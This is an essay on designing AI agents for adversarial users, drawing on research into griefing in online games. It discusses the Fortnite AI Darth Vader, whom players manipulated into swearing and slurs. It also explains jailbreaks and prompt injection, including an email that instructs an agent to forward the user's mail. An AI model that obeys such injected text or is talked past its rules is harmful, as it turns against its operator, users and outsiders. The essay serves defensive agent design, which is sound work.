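# Designing AI agents for adversarial users: lessons from griefing in online games

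## What griefing is and how it reaches AI agents

Griefing is deliberately spoiling other people's use of a shared system, for enjoyment or gain. The word comes from online games, whose designers have tried to contain griefers for more than thirty years. AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, now serve strangers and groups, and some of these users behave much like griefers. Game designers' experience is therefore of some use to people who build agents, although agents differ from games in important ways.

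On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking AI version of Darth Vader to Fortnite, its online game in which players fight until one person or team remains. Players who defeated Vader could recruit him, and their whole team could then take turns talking to him by voice (Epic Games, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered*, 2025). Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and a speech model from ElevenLabs delivered them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Jones's family had agreed to the project.

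Players got Darth Vader to swear the same day. When one of them cursed at him, he cursed back, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, and in another clip he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic said he was answering a prompt about "carcinogens" (the word was presumably British slang for a cigarette). In a statement included in GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, the company said it corrected the swearing within 30 minutes. Players then found other ways to wear down the character's safeguards and got him to produce slurs again, Kotaku reported.

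Epic launched Vader with safeguards. It had written instructions and filters for the model, and a person who looked through the game's files found prohibitions on sexual language, politics, human trafficking and more. The feature was off for children until a parent turned it on. Epic told Game File that if a player repeatedly tried to make Vader break his instructions, Vader would leave the squad and that player could not recruit him again in the same session.

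### Griefing and its neighbours

Research definitions only partly settle whether those players were griefing. Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew's *Participant Observation of Griefing in a Journey Through World of Warcraft* describes griefing as an antisocial act that a player performs intentionally to disrupt another's game and cause grief, and that the griefer enjoys. *Griefers versus the griefed* widens the motive to "personal enjoyment or gain", and griefers often want both. Inverse's *How an online prank became the most hated type of in-game harassment* reprints a forum post from 2000 in which a player of the early online game Ultima Online describes a griefer who took 1,600 units of wood, laughed at the owners, offered to sell it back for 500 gold, and kept it after they paid. He gave it up only when they called the game's staff. Very little in either definition is specific to games. If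 "game experience" is replaced with "use of a shared system", both also apply to a chat group, a workplace tool or an AI agent.

Cheating is different from griefing, though one person can do both. In *Addressing Network Packet-based Cheats in Multiplayer Games*, Cai, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2025) count behaviour as cheating only if it is both unfair, meaning it gives an advantage over other players, and unauthorised, meaning it violates controls the developers set. Software that automatically aims a player's gun meets both conditions. Using an expensive controller isn't cheating, because game companies generally tolerate the advantage it gives. An insult isn't cheating either, because it gives no advantage, but it may well be griefing, which requires neither an advantage nor any tampering. Epic Games' community rules forbid cheating and griefing separately.

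Greedy play is harder to distinguish from griefing. In mob camping, the usual example, a player stands where monsters appear and kills each one, so others who need those kills have to wait. The researchers Foo and Koivisto, as quoted on the reference site Grafiati, use "greed play" for acts that benefit only the person who does them and are not specifically meant to disrupt. They still call it "a subtle form of grief play". *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014), which reviews this research, says the difference lies in motive, since a greedy player usually wants to win.

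Two episodes from the fieldwork of Achterbosch and colleagues show how similar greed and griefing can look from outside. The lead author spent more than 490 hours in the fantasy game World of Warcraft, and early on he kept meeting players who killed the monsters he needed. They were greedy, or just impatient. In 2016 the game's developers removed the problem by letting players share the credit for a kill. A stranger then followed the author around, hit each animal once to claim a share, and refused to collect the loot, which prevented the author from skinning the carcass. The stranger added that he was not even on that quest. He was using a feature meant for cooperation to annoy someone, and apparently got nothing else out of it. This fit the definition of griefing, although the author thought the loss too small to worry about.

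Some games allow rough play that others prohibit. CCP Games, the maker of the space game EVE Online, confirms in *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* that it permits scams, confidence tricks and theft between players, but not scams that use a charity as a front. World of Warcraft's terms prohibit scamming, and in a survey of 1,028 players that Achterbosch and colleagues draw on, 87.7% called it griefing.

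### Why players disagree about the boundary

Every definition of griefing depends on the player's intention, which other players cannot see and which the accused will usually describe differently. For *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture*, Lin and Sun (2005) interviewed 53 people about two online games popular in Taiwan and read the players' forums. Whenever someone on a forum called an act griefing, someone else almost always replied that it was not. Some interviewees used bots, programs that play on a person's behalf, to raise their own ranking, yet condemned other players for doing the same. Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale* that children are sometimes labelled griefers because they do not know a community's unwritten customs.

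Most of those customs are unwritten. Jiang and colleagues searched for a code of conduct for each of the 9,586 multiplayer games on Steam, the largest marketplace for PC games, and found one for 350 of them. Their search tool was right in 91% of the cases they checked by hand, so the count is approximate, but errors at that rate would still leave most games without a code. Even a company with a settled policy may apply it differently in different parts of a game. Askiras (2014), in *GM Post*, summarises a statement by CCP's staff that the company has never condoned griefing of new players in the star systems where they learn the game. A beginner who leaves those systems for lawless space is a valid target.

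The deepest disagreement is over who gets to decide what counts as griefing. Many players argue that nothing the game allows can be griefing, but Achterbosch and colleagues found that people on the receiving end more often disagree. The lead author had been on both sides. He once helped a friend kill an enemy player who was busy with a quest, and felt that this was part of the war between the game's two factions. On another day, a band of far stronger players waited beside a portal he had to use and killed him repeatedly, which he called griefing without hesitation. Most survey respondents said it was griefing to disrupt a team by deliberately getting everyone killed (90.3%) or to flood the chat with junk (86.1%). On mob camping, however, 14.6% said it was griefing, 35.7% said it was not, and about half said it depends.

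A player who got Vader to swear could make the same defence, that the game allowed it, and it wouldn't be absurd. Game File described the internet that day as full of people testing what they could get him to say, and most of them probably wanted a funny clip and had no victim in mind. Epic's penalty is for repeated attempts, so Epic doesn't have to judge motive. Ordinary players seem to reason similarly, since Lin and Sun found that only repeat offenders were stigmatised as griefers.

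### AI agents and the people who use them

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that can also plan and act through tools such as email, payments or files. If a user asks it to move a meeting, it can read the calendar, pick a time and write to the other people invited. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its rules, usually through written instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Epic was Vader's operator. A month after the launch, Epic announced plans to let people who build their own games inside Fortnite create AI characters too, according to CGMagazine's *State of Unreal 2025*. This would put many more people in charge of characters like him.

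Vader was a relatively simple agent. The model supplied only his conversation, so players could manipulate only what he said. The same kind of persuasion could get an agent that can make payments to send someone money.

Agents are most exposed to griefing in public-facing and multi-user deployments. Strangers can address a public-facing agent with little or no screening, as with the assistant on a shop's website. In a multi-user deployment, one agent serves several people at once, for example in a group chat or a workplace. Vader was both public-facing and multi-user, since anyone who won the fight could recruit him and the whole squad then shared him.

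An adversarial user is someone who tries to make the agent act against its operator, other users or outsiders (people who do not use the agent but can be harmed by its actions). The term covers both bored teenagers and professional thieves, so designers have less need to argue about what counts as griefing. One common method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own rules. It may be a long role-play that makes the forbidden answer seem part of a story, or an innocent-sounding question that leads the model to say a forbidden word, as the one about carcinogens did, whether or not the player planned it.

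In prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of that material as one run of text, and it may follow a command from any part of it. If a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the rest to an unfamiliar address, the agent may comply, even though the attacker has never spoken to it and the user has done nothing unusual.

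Second Life is an online world whose residents build most of its contents. According to the Second Life Wiki, griefers there offer free objects, and the attack begins when a resident accepts one and wears it or sets it down. Some residents had to clear everything off their land because of one small, invisible object that kept copying itself and sending messages.

### Who gets hurt

Attacks on AI agents fall into three kinds according to the victim. The first kind harms the operator. Epic had to make hurried, public repairs to a character that belongs to Disney. Every reply also costs money to generate, and developers of AI-voiced characters told Game File that players can run up a company's bills simply by talking more. Attacks on the operator's machines are a counterpart in games. The Second Life Wiki describes self-replicating objects that can spread across a whole region, and other abuses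 of server capacity that slow everyone else's programs to 2% of their normal speed. These attacks hurt residents at least as much as they hurt Linden Lab, the company that runs Second Life. Older games have no good counterpart to turning an operator's own agent against it, because a scripted character can say only the lines its writers gave it.

In the second kind, the victims are other users of the same agent. A member of a team might tell the shared assistant to delete a colleague's files, or coax it into repeating what the colleague told it in confidence. This kind is the closest match to games, where most griefing targets other players. Inverse cites players who blind their own side with a flash grenade in Counter-Strike or keep building walls around a teammate in Fortnite. Players could also have used Vader this way. Epic's penalty removed him from the whole squad, so a player who wanted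 to spoil the game for the others could have provoked him until he left.

The third kind harms outsiders. A user might have an agent send abuse to a stranger, publish a false accusation or place orders in someone else's name. Games have no real counterpart, because nothing a character does in the game can reach a person who isn't playing. The nearest thing is harassment that starts in a game and continues outside it. Epic Games' rules ban doxing (publishing someone's private details) and swatting (making a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home). *Policy Update* (CCP Falcon, 2018) announced a policy on real-life threats and harassment from the maker of EVE. But a player who makes a false emergency call does so by telephone, outside the game, whereas a user can harm an outsider through the agent itself if it has email and a payment card.

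To defend an agent, a designer first works out who attacks it, what they want, and how far the incentives that restrain griefers in games still apply. The designer then limits what any user can make the agent do, decides whose instructions count when several people share it, and uses reputation to set how far to trust each of them. The next steps are to detect abuse, settle who judges it, and choose sanctions. The designer also has to test the agent with hostile users and correct it both before and after launch. By then, the designer can see more clearly which lessons from games carry over.

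## Who attacks, and what they want

### Killers, scammers and achievers

Game designers' best-known model of griefers comes from Richard Bartle, who wrote the first MUD (multi-user dungeon, a text-based online world) with Roy Trubshaw. In *Players Who Suit MUDs* (1996), Bartle sorted players into four types by what they enjoy. Achievers want treasure and advancement, explorers want to know how the world works, socialisers want company, and killers want to impose themselves on other people. A killer usually does this by attacking someone's character, though Bartle allowed that in rare cases the imposition is helpful. He was blunter in an earlier version, *Who Plays MUAs?*, where he wrote that killers "get their kicks from causing distress to other players".

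Designers of online worlds often treat Bartle's 1996 essay as essential reading, as the designer Raph Koster notes in *Who Are These People Anyway?*, but its evidence is thin. Bartle explains in *Background to Players Who Suit MUDs* that the essay began as his summary of a long discussion among the "wizzes", the senior players of a game called MUD2, and that he then watched to see whether the summary was basically correct. The four types are therefore what experienced players believed about one game. Designers can learn from them that some people join to find victims, but not how many.

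Lin and Sun recount that Bartle later also classified players by self-awareness. He called killers who act on a plan "politicians" and killers who do not know what they are doing "griefers". The griefers are often beginners who will grow out of it. This use of "griefer" is unusual because it leaves out intent.

*Defining grief play in MMORPGs* (Foo and Koivisto, 2004) classifies acts instead of people. It divides grief play in massively multiplayer online role-playing games (MMORPGs), where thousands of players share one world, into harassment, power imposition, scamming and greed play. *Deception in video games* (Rubin and Camm, 2013) describes harassment as inciting an emotional reaction and power imposition as exerting superiority. Classifying acts is more useful for design than listing personalities, because each kind of act depends on a different reward. A harasser gets little from a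 victim who doesn't react, but a scammer who gets the goods doesn't care how the victim feels.

Nick Yee's *Faces of Grief* reports a correlation of 0.40 between griefing and achievement motives among 1,995 survey respondents. Yee calls this high, but it means that either motive accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other. That leaves plenty of room for achievers who never grief anyone and griefers who don't care about progress. Yee explains the correlation by arguing that both groups want power and control, achievers over the game world and griefers over other players. The correlation is consistent with that explanation, but also with others, such as that people who play a great deal end up doing more of everything.

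*Griefers versus the griefed* later narrowed the link a little by applying Yee's ten motivational factors to self-identified griefers and to players who had been griefed. The griefers ranked advancement, game mechanics and competition highest. Griefed players also cared about advancement and mechanics, but ranked competition significantly lower. If this holds generally, griefers share the desire to get ahead with most players but are more likely to want to beat somebody.

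Victims' stories support the idea that power matters to griefers. The game design blog Zen of Design (2011) argues that killing a player twenty times in a row is fun because the victim can't stop it. Yee noticed that many griefers prefer subtler domination. A 53-year-old woman told him about a World of Warcraft character who followed hers around in his underwear, declared his love and joined her group. She played along, even after he got her killed by a boar and beat her in a duel while her controls were stuck. When she thanked him for the role-playing, he called her a "sick freak" and heckled her in front of a crowd. For most of that time he had seemed like a friendly eccentric, and he gained nothing that the game would count toward a score.

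### Griefers who blame someone else

Lin and Sun's interviews with players in Taiwan suggest that a designer who pictures griefers as a separate kind of person will miss most of them. Only four of the 53 interviewees called themselves griefers. A few griefers, however, operated openly, formed their own clans and were proud of it. One wrote that he felt honoured to be wanted by six rival clans, and another told the researchers, "You pay to play with unintelligent artificial characters, I pay to play you." These players claimed that good griefing took skill and had its own rules.

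The larger group griefed now and then, barely noticed they were doing it, and accused others of it. They also wanted stricter rules. The Taiwanese term for a griefer, "white-eyed", describes someone who looks without seeing. On the forums, some players used it only for people who didn't understand the game, and called someone who understood and griefed anyway a "bad guy". Players were quick to call beginners "white-eyed", along with anyone who seemed to be of junior high school age.

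Lin and Sun argue that players call griefers childish as a way of coping with strangers. In a playground, children and adults mostly keep to their own groups, but in an online game nobody can tell how old anyone is. Calling griefers childish lets players feel that griefers belong to some other group and treat their own lapses as honest mistakes. Almost all the interviewees imagined griefers as a sort of person they did not know. Yet when asked who *might* grief, most players thought that anyone could. One account could hold three or four characters, so a player could rob people with one and pass the loot to another with a good reputation.

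Operators of AI agents can easily make the same error. If they picture an attacker as an outsider, they may build good defences against strangers and none against a paying customer with a grudge, or a colleague who finds it funny to make the team's assistant misbehave.

### What volunteers can tell a researcher

The largest attempt to sort griefers by motive is Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew's *A taxonomy of griefer type by motivation* (2017). It identifies eight types, based on a survey with 1,188 responses and later interviews with 15 people. Some of the types match earlier research, but others, including the retaliator and the elitist, were new.

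Retaliators and elitists both appear in other reports of griefing. One woman told Yee that after she dismissed a player from her following in Asheron's Call, he spread rumours that she was a thief and sent friends to harass her. When she blocked him, he continued from other people's accounts, and she eventually left the server. An elitist might resemble the strangers in Achterbosch and colleagues' World of Warcraft fieldwork, who called the lead author an idiot because he asked the way through a dungeon he had never visited. Neither type is quite Bartle's killer. The retaliator wants one particular person to suffer and would have no interest in a random victim.

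Rubin and Camm came closer to hearing griefers talk among themselves. They analysed 80 posts, none prompted by a researcher, from a thread on Something Awful, a comedy forum. The griefers were mostly positive or neutral about griefing, and about 15% reported using deception, such as luring or trapping someone. They also describe "casual griefing", in which a player refuses to follow the rules purely for entertainment. Rubin and Camm compared the posts with ten email interviews, whose subjects mostly saw griefing as harassment or as a show of superiority. Those ten were mainly victims, so the comparison doesn't show that griefers answer differently when a researcher is listening.

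Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who chose to take part. Someone who posts in a thread of griefing stories probably has a good story and few regrets. Achterbosch and colleagues describe their survey population as representative, but the sample still depends on who chose to answer, and the people Lin and Sun found to be griefing without admitting it would presumably not report themselves as griefers. Samples like these can show that a motive exists and how people justify it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. A designer can use the typologies as a checklist of attackers to plan for, but shouldn't set priorities by the size of each group.

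### The first people to attack chatbots

The same caution applies to the best interview study of people who attack language models, *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They approached the people who posted most about breaking chatbots and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included software engineers, academics, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

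Most of the 28 participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would wonder whether a model would do something and spend an hour or two trying to find out. A third tried to get a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a conversation about their feelings instead, and found it funnier than the fight would have been. These people often enjoyed being surprised, and a failed attempt could surprise them as much as a successful one. Others preferred a fixed goal, such as getting the model to propose a crime, and one participant set friends and family the same challenge.

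Many participants cared about having an audience. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Another, who used to perform improv comedy, saw publishing an exchange and replying to the comments as part of the play. Some participants attacked models for a living, and others hoped to be hired to do it.

Many also worried that flaws would reach more important systems if nobody exposed them in public. One wanted people to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have AI under control, and that the safeguards would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Participants disagreed about which failures mattered. Several doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem, and one said that if a private chatbot is rude to the only person who sees it, "who cares". But he objected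 when people tricked chatbots on social media into insulting others, which he called "trolling people indirectly through a bot". This is griefing through an AI system, and he described it as something that had already happened.

All the participants said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues accept that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. The researchers also looked for people who shared their attempts openly, and they define the activity, which they call red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), as non-malicious. A thief who found a profitable flaw would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the participants' good intentions are partly a result of where the researchers looked. To their credit, they avoid counting how many participants held each view, and argue that a method only one person uses is still a method people can use.

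The study is now dated. One participant estimated that the active community on Twitter was a dozen people at most. By June 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). There is no reason to expect that population as a whole to share the motives of a few enthusiasts trying a new technology in its first weeks, although some of its members surely do.

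More recent interviews have the opposite limitation. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing models, and observe that people in this field usually picture the threat as a malicious actor trying to break the system. The interviews therefore record how practitioners imagine attackers. Neither study included anyone who admitted attacking an AI system to rob, frighten or humiliate someone, so designers have to infer much of what they assume about such people from what those people would stand to gain.

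### Profit, embarrassment and hostility to AI

Attackers in games can profit, but the gains mostly stay inside the game. Lin and Sun's interviewees mentioned cheating people out of valuable equipment 12 times, almost as often as swearing at others for no reason (13 times). Some players bought game currency with real money and spent it on equipment, so stolen equipment could have a cash value. An attacker can get money much more directly from an agent with access to a payment card or a customer database. Inie and colleagues' participants named phone scams, spam and automated break-ins as possible harms. They were predicting without inside knowledge, but their predictions are reasonable.

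Someone who attacks for profit would behave unlike most griefers. They don't need the agent to be funny or the victim to be upset, and would rather nobody noticed the attack. They lose nothing by being polite. If the agent refuses, they would try again as long as the expected takings exceed the cost of trying.

Games give little scope for embarrassing the operator, but an AI agent speaks in its operator's name and can say almost anything. A person with a grievance against Epic or Disney could have made Darth Vader swear for that purpose instead of for a laugh. The participant who wanted to discredit Altman's assurances is the nearest thing to direct evidence. For him, embarrassment was a means of warning the public. A dismissed employee, a competitor or an angry customer might want it for its own sake. All of them need something they can show to other people, which gives the operator a modest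 advantage: a short, boring reply makes a poor screenshot. (An absurd refusal can make a very good one.)

Hostility to AI itself has no close equivalent in games. A griefer normally needs the game to keep running, because that is where the victims are. A person who thinks AI is taking people's jobs, degrading art or endangering everyone may want the operator to give up and shut the agent down. Such a person would naturally try to raise the operator's costs and damage its reputation. Customers who depend on the agent would suffer too, perhaps without the attacker intending it. An agent that has visibly replaced a human worker seems more likely to be attacked than one that sorts a company's invoices.

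It is hard to say how often people sabotage AI agents because they oppose AI. Many people might sympathise, since only 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society, according to the Pew figures in TechSpot, but sympathy does not imply a willingness to attack. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 16% expect society to benefit, then at least 33% use them without expecting that, presumably most of them for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes or doing homework. Most activists also have lawful options, such as campaigning or refusing to use the products. For now, opposition to AI is best treated as a plausible motive for sabotage, of unknown frequency. It deserves attention mainly because the usual deterrents may fail, since someone who attacks an agent on principle may regard a ban much as the Taiwanese griefer regarded being wanted by six clans.

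### Rudeness to chatbots

Swearing at a chatbot is a poor sign of any of these motives. In November 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at one or insulted it. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, credits the technology site TechRadar, which ran the story a day earlier as Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026). The figure comes from Searchable, an analytics company that analysed 8 million messages Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. It found 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) calls the research a survey, but Searchable didn't ask people how they behave.

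*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot failed in an ordinary way, by ignoring an instruction, giving a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstanding the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Some of those users may have just failed in an attempt at misuse, while others may have had a harmless question turned down. The remaining 40% is unexplained, and counting swear words can't show how many of those users were trying to make the chatbot do something it shouldn't.

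The outlets give different figures for whether swearing works. 葉 reports a success rate of 24% for users who were insulting and 35% for those who were not. 24 Канал quotes two of the people behind the report, who say that 31% of complaints with swearing were fixed and 35% stayed unfixed, while 41% of calm complaints were fixed and 24% stayed unfixed. 葉 seems to have mistaken the unfixed shares for the fixed ones. Calm users did better in both versions, but people may also swear more at problems that are harder to fix.

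Estimates of how many people are rude to chatbots depend heavily on the question asked. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* cites a survey in which nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at a chatbot in frustration. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, only 7% of 2,000 respondents described themselves as sometimes impolite to AI. Both figures can be true, since someone who swore at a chatbot once can still consider themselves polite.

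Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (quoted in Shanklin, 2026, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*). *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that frustration, criticism and testing remain acceptable. The rule concerns how people treat the model, which is separate from whether they use it to harm anyone. A user who shouted at Claude for hours about a work task could therefore break the rule, while a polite fraudster would comply with it.

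### Motives and possible deterrents

An operator has three simple ways to discourage an attacker: close the account, make the agent's replies dull, or charge more. The table is a rough guide to which motives each would affect. Entries marked E rest on evidence from the studies above, often from a handful of people or a single story, and those marked I are inferences. Attackers will often fit several rows.

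| Motive | Reward sought | Likely victim | Would a lost account put them off? | Would a dull response? | Would a higher price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over others | A victim who cannot stop it (E) | Other users (E), outsiders (I) | Less so if they enjoy notoriety (I) | Only if the human victim also stays calm (I) | A game subscription did not stop open griefers (E) |
| Revenge | The suffering of a particular person (E) | That person (E) | Unlikely: a blocked harasser returned on other people's accounts (E) | No (I) | Probably not (I) |
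| Competitive advantage | Rank, progress or a larger share (E) | Other users (E) | Yes, if the account holds the progress (I) | No (I) | Yes, once it exceeds the gain (I) |
| Curiosity and fun | A surprising answer or a solved puzzle (E) | Often nobody, sometimes the operator (I) | Somewhat (I) | Often, though some will take a refusal as a challenge (I) | Often (I) |
| Attention | An audience (E) | The operator (I) | Not once the clip is public (I) | Yes (I) | Slightly (I) |
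| Concern about harm | Public proof that safeguards fail (E) | The operator's reputation (I) | No (I) | Only if the safeguards really hold (I) | Slightly (I) |
| Embarrassing the operator | A failure that others can see (I) | The operator (I) | No (I) | Yes, unless the refusal is itself ridiculous (I) | Slightly (I) |
| Profit | Money, goods or data (I) | The operator, other users or outsiders (I) | Only if a new account costs more than the next theft would bring in (I) | No (I) | Yes, once it exceeds the expected takings (I) |
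| Hostility to AI | An agent that is costly, discredited or withdrawn (I) | The operator, and customers who rely on the agent (I) | No (I) | Little, since every reply still costs the operator money (I) | Yes, for attacks that need many messages (I) |

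## How the incentives differ from those in games

Closing an account, making replies dull and charging more can each discourage an attacker only by making an attack less rewarding or more expensive. A simple model shows how much difference they can make. An attack pays when

*V* > *C* + *p* × *S*

where *V* is the value of the attack to the attacker, *C* is what it costs to carry out, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *S* is the sanction, meaning what the attacker loses if caught.

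The table shows how the result of an attack changes with what the attacker has to lose. In arbitrary units, the attacker spends 1 unit on an attack worth 5. A throwaway account is one so easy to replace that its holder gives up almost nothing by losing it.

| What the attacker could lose | Chance of being caught | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game account worth 40 | 30% | 5 − 1 − 12 | −8 |
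| A throwaway account worth 0.5 | 30% | 5 − 1 − 0.15 | 3.85 |
| A throwaway account worth 0.5 | 100% | 5 − 1 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A deposit of 13.3 | 30% | 5 − 1 − 4 | About 0 |

The owner of the game account would lose by attacking, and would only break even if the chance of being caught fell to 10%. The holder of the throwaway account gains even if certain to be caught. An operator that gives out free accounts therefore gets almost no deterrence from better detection. (Detection that stops an attack before it succeeds is still valuable, because the attacker then never gets the 5.)

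A deposit that users forfeit for abuse would have to exceed about 13.3 units, which is the attacker's profit of 4 divided by the 30% chance of being caught. If the operator wrongly punished 1% of honest users, a deposit of 14 would cost honest users an average of 0.14 each. Many people would also leave if a shop's assistant required a deposit before telling them the opening hours.

The model assumes that attackers know these four quantities, weigh them rationally and keep the full value of the attack even when caught. Many griefers do none of this. The model is most useful for working out which of the quantities changes when a designer moves from games to AI agents.

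### The griefing factor

An operator rarely knows what an attack is worth to the attacker. Blockchain designers have a measure that doesn't depend on this value, called the griefing factor, which is the damage an attack does to its victims divided by what it costs the attacker. In *Discouragement Attacks*, Buterin (2018) gives the factor as *N* if an attacker can give up $1 to make the other participants lose $*N*. The factor is infinite if the attacker can do harm for nothing or at a profit.

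The term comes from gamers' slang, according to *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*. In the paper's example, Alice can earn $1 by making the expected move in a game. If she makes a different move, she loses that dollar and Bob loses $2, so her griefing factor is 2. A designer can calculate this without knowing why Alice might want to hurt Bob. The paper also gives each player a threshold, the lowest griefing factor at which that player is willing to attack. Someone with a threshold of 5 will spend $1 to do $5 of damage but not to do $4. The designer aims to keep the griefing factor of every available attack below the thresholds of the likely players.

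Buterin shows how changing the rules can lower the factor. In some blockchains, participants called validators deposit money and earn rewards for confirming transactions. If slightly more than half of them agree to ignore everyone else's messages, the victims earn nothing and the attackers at first lose nothing, so the factor is infinite. Buterin proposes cutting every validator's reward whenever messages are missing. The attackers then lose money too, and the factor falls to between 2 and 3.

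The remedy also costs innocent validators money, and it lets a minority hurt the majority by going offline, though with a griefing factor of at most 1. Epic's penalty also affects innocent players, since it removes Darth Vader from the whole squad, and its griefing factor is probably much worse.

Suppose a user puts $1 worth of effort into a request that makes an agent use $20 of the operator's computing. The griefing factor is 20. If the operator charges $10 per request, the attacker loses $11 and the operator loses only $10 after the fee, so the factor falls to about 0.9. A flat monthly subscription helps much less because, once the attacker has paid it, each further request takes only effort.

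Reports of real incidents seldom give both the attackers' cost and the victim's loss, which are needed to calculate the griefing factor. In July 2025, 50 people in San Francisco ordered driverless taxis from Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. They didn't get in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in all, according to the organiser, Riley Walz, quoted in The Independent. Waymo then stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025), but no figure for the lost business has been published. Each $250 of Waymo's net losses would add 1 to the griefing factor.

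The measure is poorly suited to harm with no obvious price, such as a humiliated victim's distress. It also can't rank profitable thefts, because they all have an infinite factor, whether the victim loses $10 or a house.

### People who destroy money for nothing

Economists have tested whether people will harm others when they gain nothing by it. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, most of them students, into groups of four. The participants earned money by betting, and two people in each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. After this stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then pay, once and anonymously, to destroy other players' money, but could not keep any of it. Destroying one unit cost between 0.02 and 0.25 units, depending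 on the session, so the griefing factor ranged from 4 to 50.

In the main sessions, 62.5% of participants paid to destroy someone's money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of their earnings. The price made little difference until it reached 0.25, a level the researchers had expected to stop the destruction entirely. Lowering the griefing factor may therefore not prevent griefing, since reducing it from 50 to 10 had no noticeable effect in this experiment. However, the sums were small, and people might pay more attention to the price if an attack cost them a week's wages.

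Many of these players also had a grievance. The richest players lost the most, and disadvantaged players considered whether money had come from betting or from the arbitrary gifts. They may have thought they were correcting an injustice. Someone who attacks an agent because it replaced a colleague might feel the same way.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tested whether people would harm others without a grievance. They paired 40 students at Tilburg University anonymously and paid them to rate magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings. Destroying money was free and brought no benefit, and partners could expect to earn the same amount. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see what they had done. In another version, a random draw also destroyed some of the partner's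 money, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student was responsible, and students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions.

The researchers attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but they accept that some students may instead have destroyed money because they expected their partner to. Later experiments suggest that this fear explains much of the destruction. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had pairs play only once and charged players who chose to destroy money. According to a review of this research by Jeon and Mago (2026), *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, 25.8% of players destroyed money at a griefing factor of 5 when they could pass off the loss as chance, and 10% did so when they could not. More than half of those who destroyed money in the hidden version expected their partner to do the same to them.

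The clearest test is to let only one of the two players destroy anything, so that fear of the other player can't be the motive. Jeon and Mago report that 11% of players still destroyed something in one such study and 15.5% in another, but almost nobody did in two more. People who enjoy harm for its own sake therefore seem to be a minority, and in some settings almost absent. These percentages don't predict how many users will attack an AI agent, but they do show that *V* can be greater than zero when there is nothing to win. An operator therefore can't assume it is safe just because its agent controls nothing worth stealing.

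An AI agent can give a griefer the same kind of cover as the hidden version of the Tilburg experiment. Agents make mistakes on their own, so a user who gets one to delete a colleague's file can blame the agent, and the colleague may well believe the user. If people respond to this cover as the students did, an unreliable agent will attract more griefing than a reliable one. Boredom may matter too. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which players destroyed significantly less when they had something else to do.

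### What an attacker can lose

An old game account may hold years of progress, equipment its owner paid for, and a place in a group of friends, while a free chatbot account may hold little except old conversations. Many public-facing agents can be used without an account, in which case *S* is zero and catching the attacker has no deterrent effect.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because games have disposable identities too, such as the spare characters that Taiwanese players could use for robbery. Agent accounts are also becoming harder to give up as agents store people's files and learn their preferences. But an attacker can protect such an account by attacking from a different one. An operator estimating *S* should therefore use the price of the cheapest account that can carry out the attack, even if most customers would hate to lose theirs.

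### Distress and attention

Griefers in games often want a victim who is visibly upset. When people attack an agent, nobody has to be upset, and the reward may come from spectators instead. At the Waymo prank, the crowd cheered when another car arrived, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDOS attack* (2025). Walz posted about it under his own name in October, three months later, and called it the world's first Waymo DDoS. (In a distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS, many machines send requests at once to overwhelm a system.)

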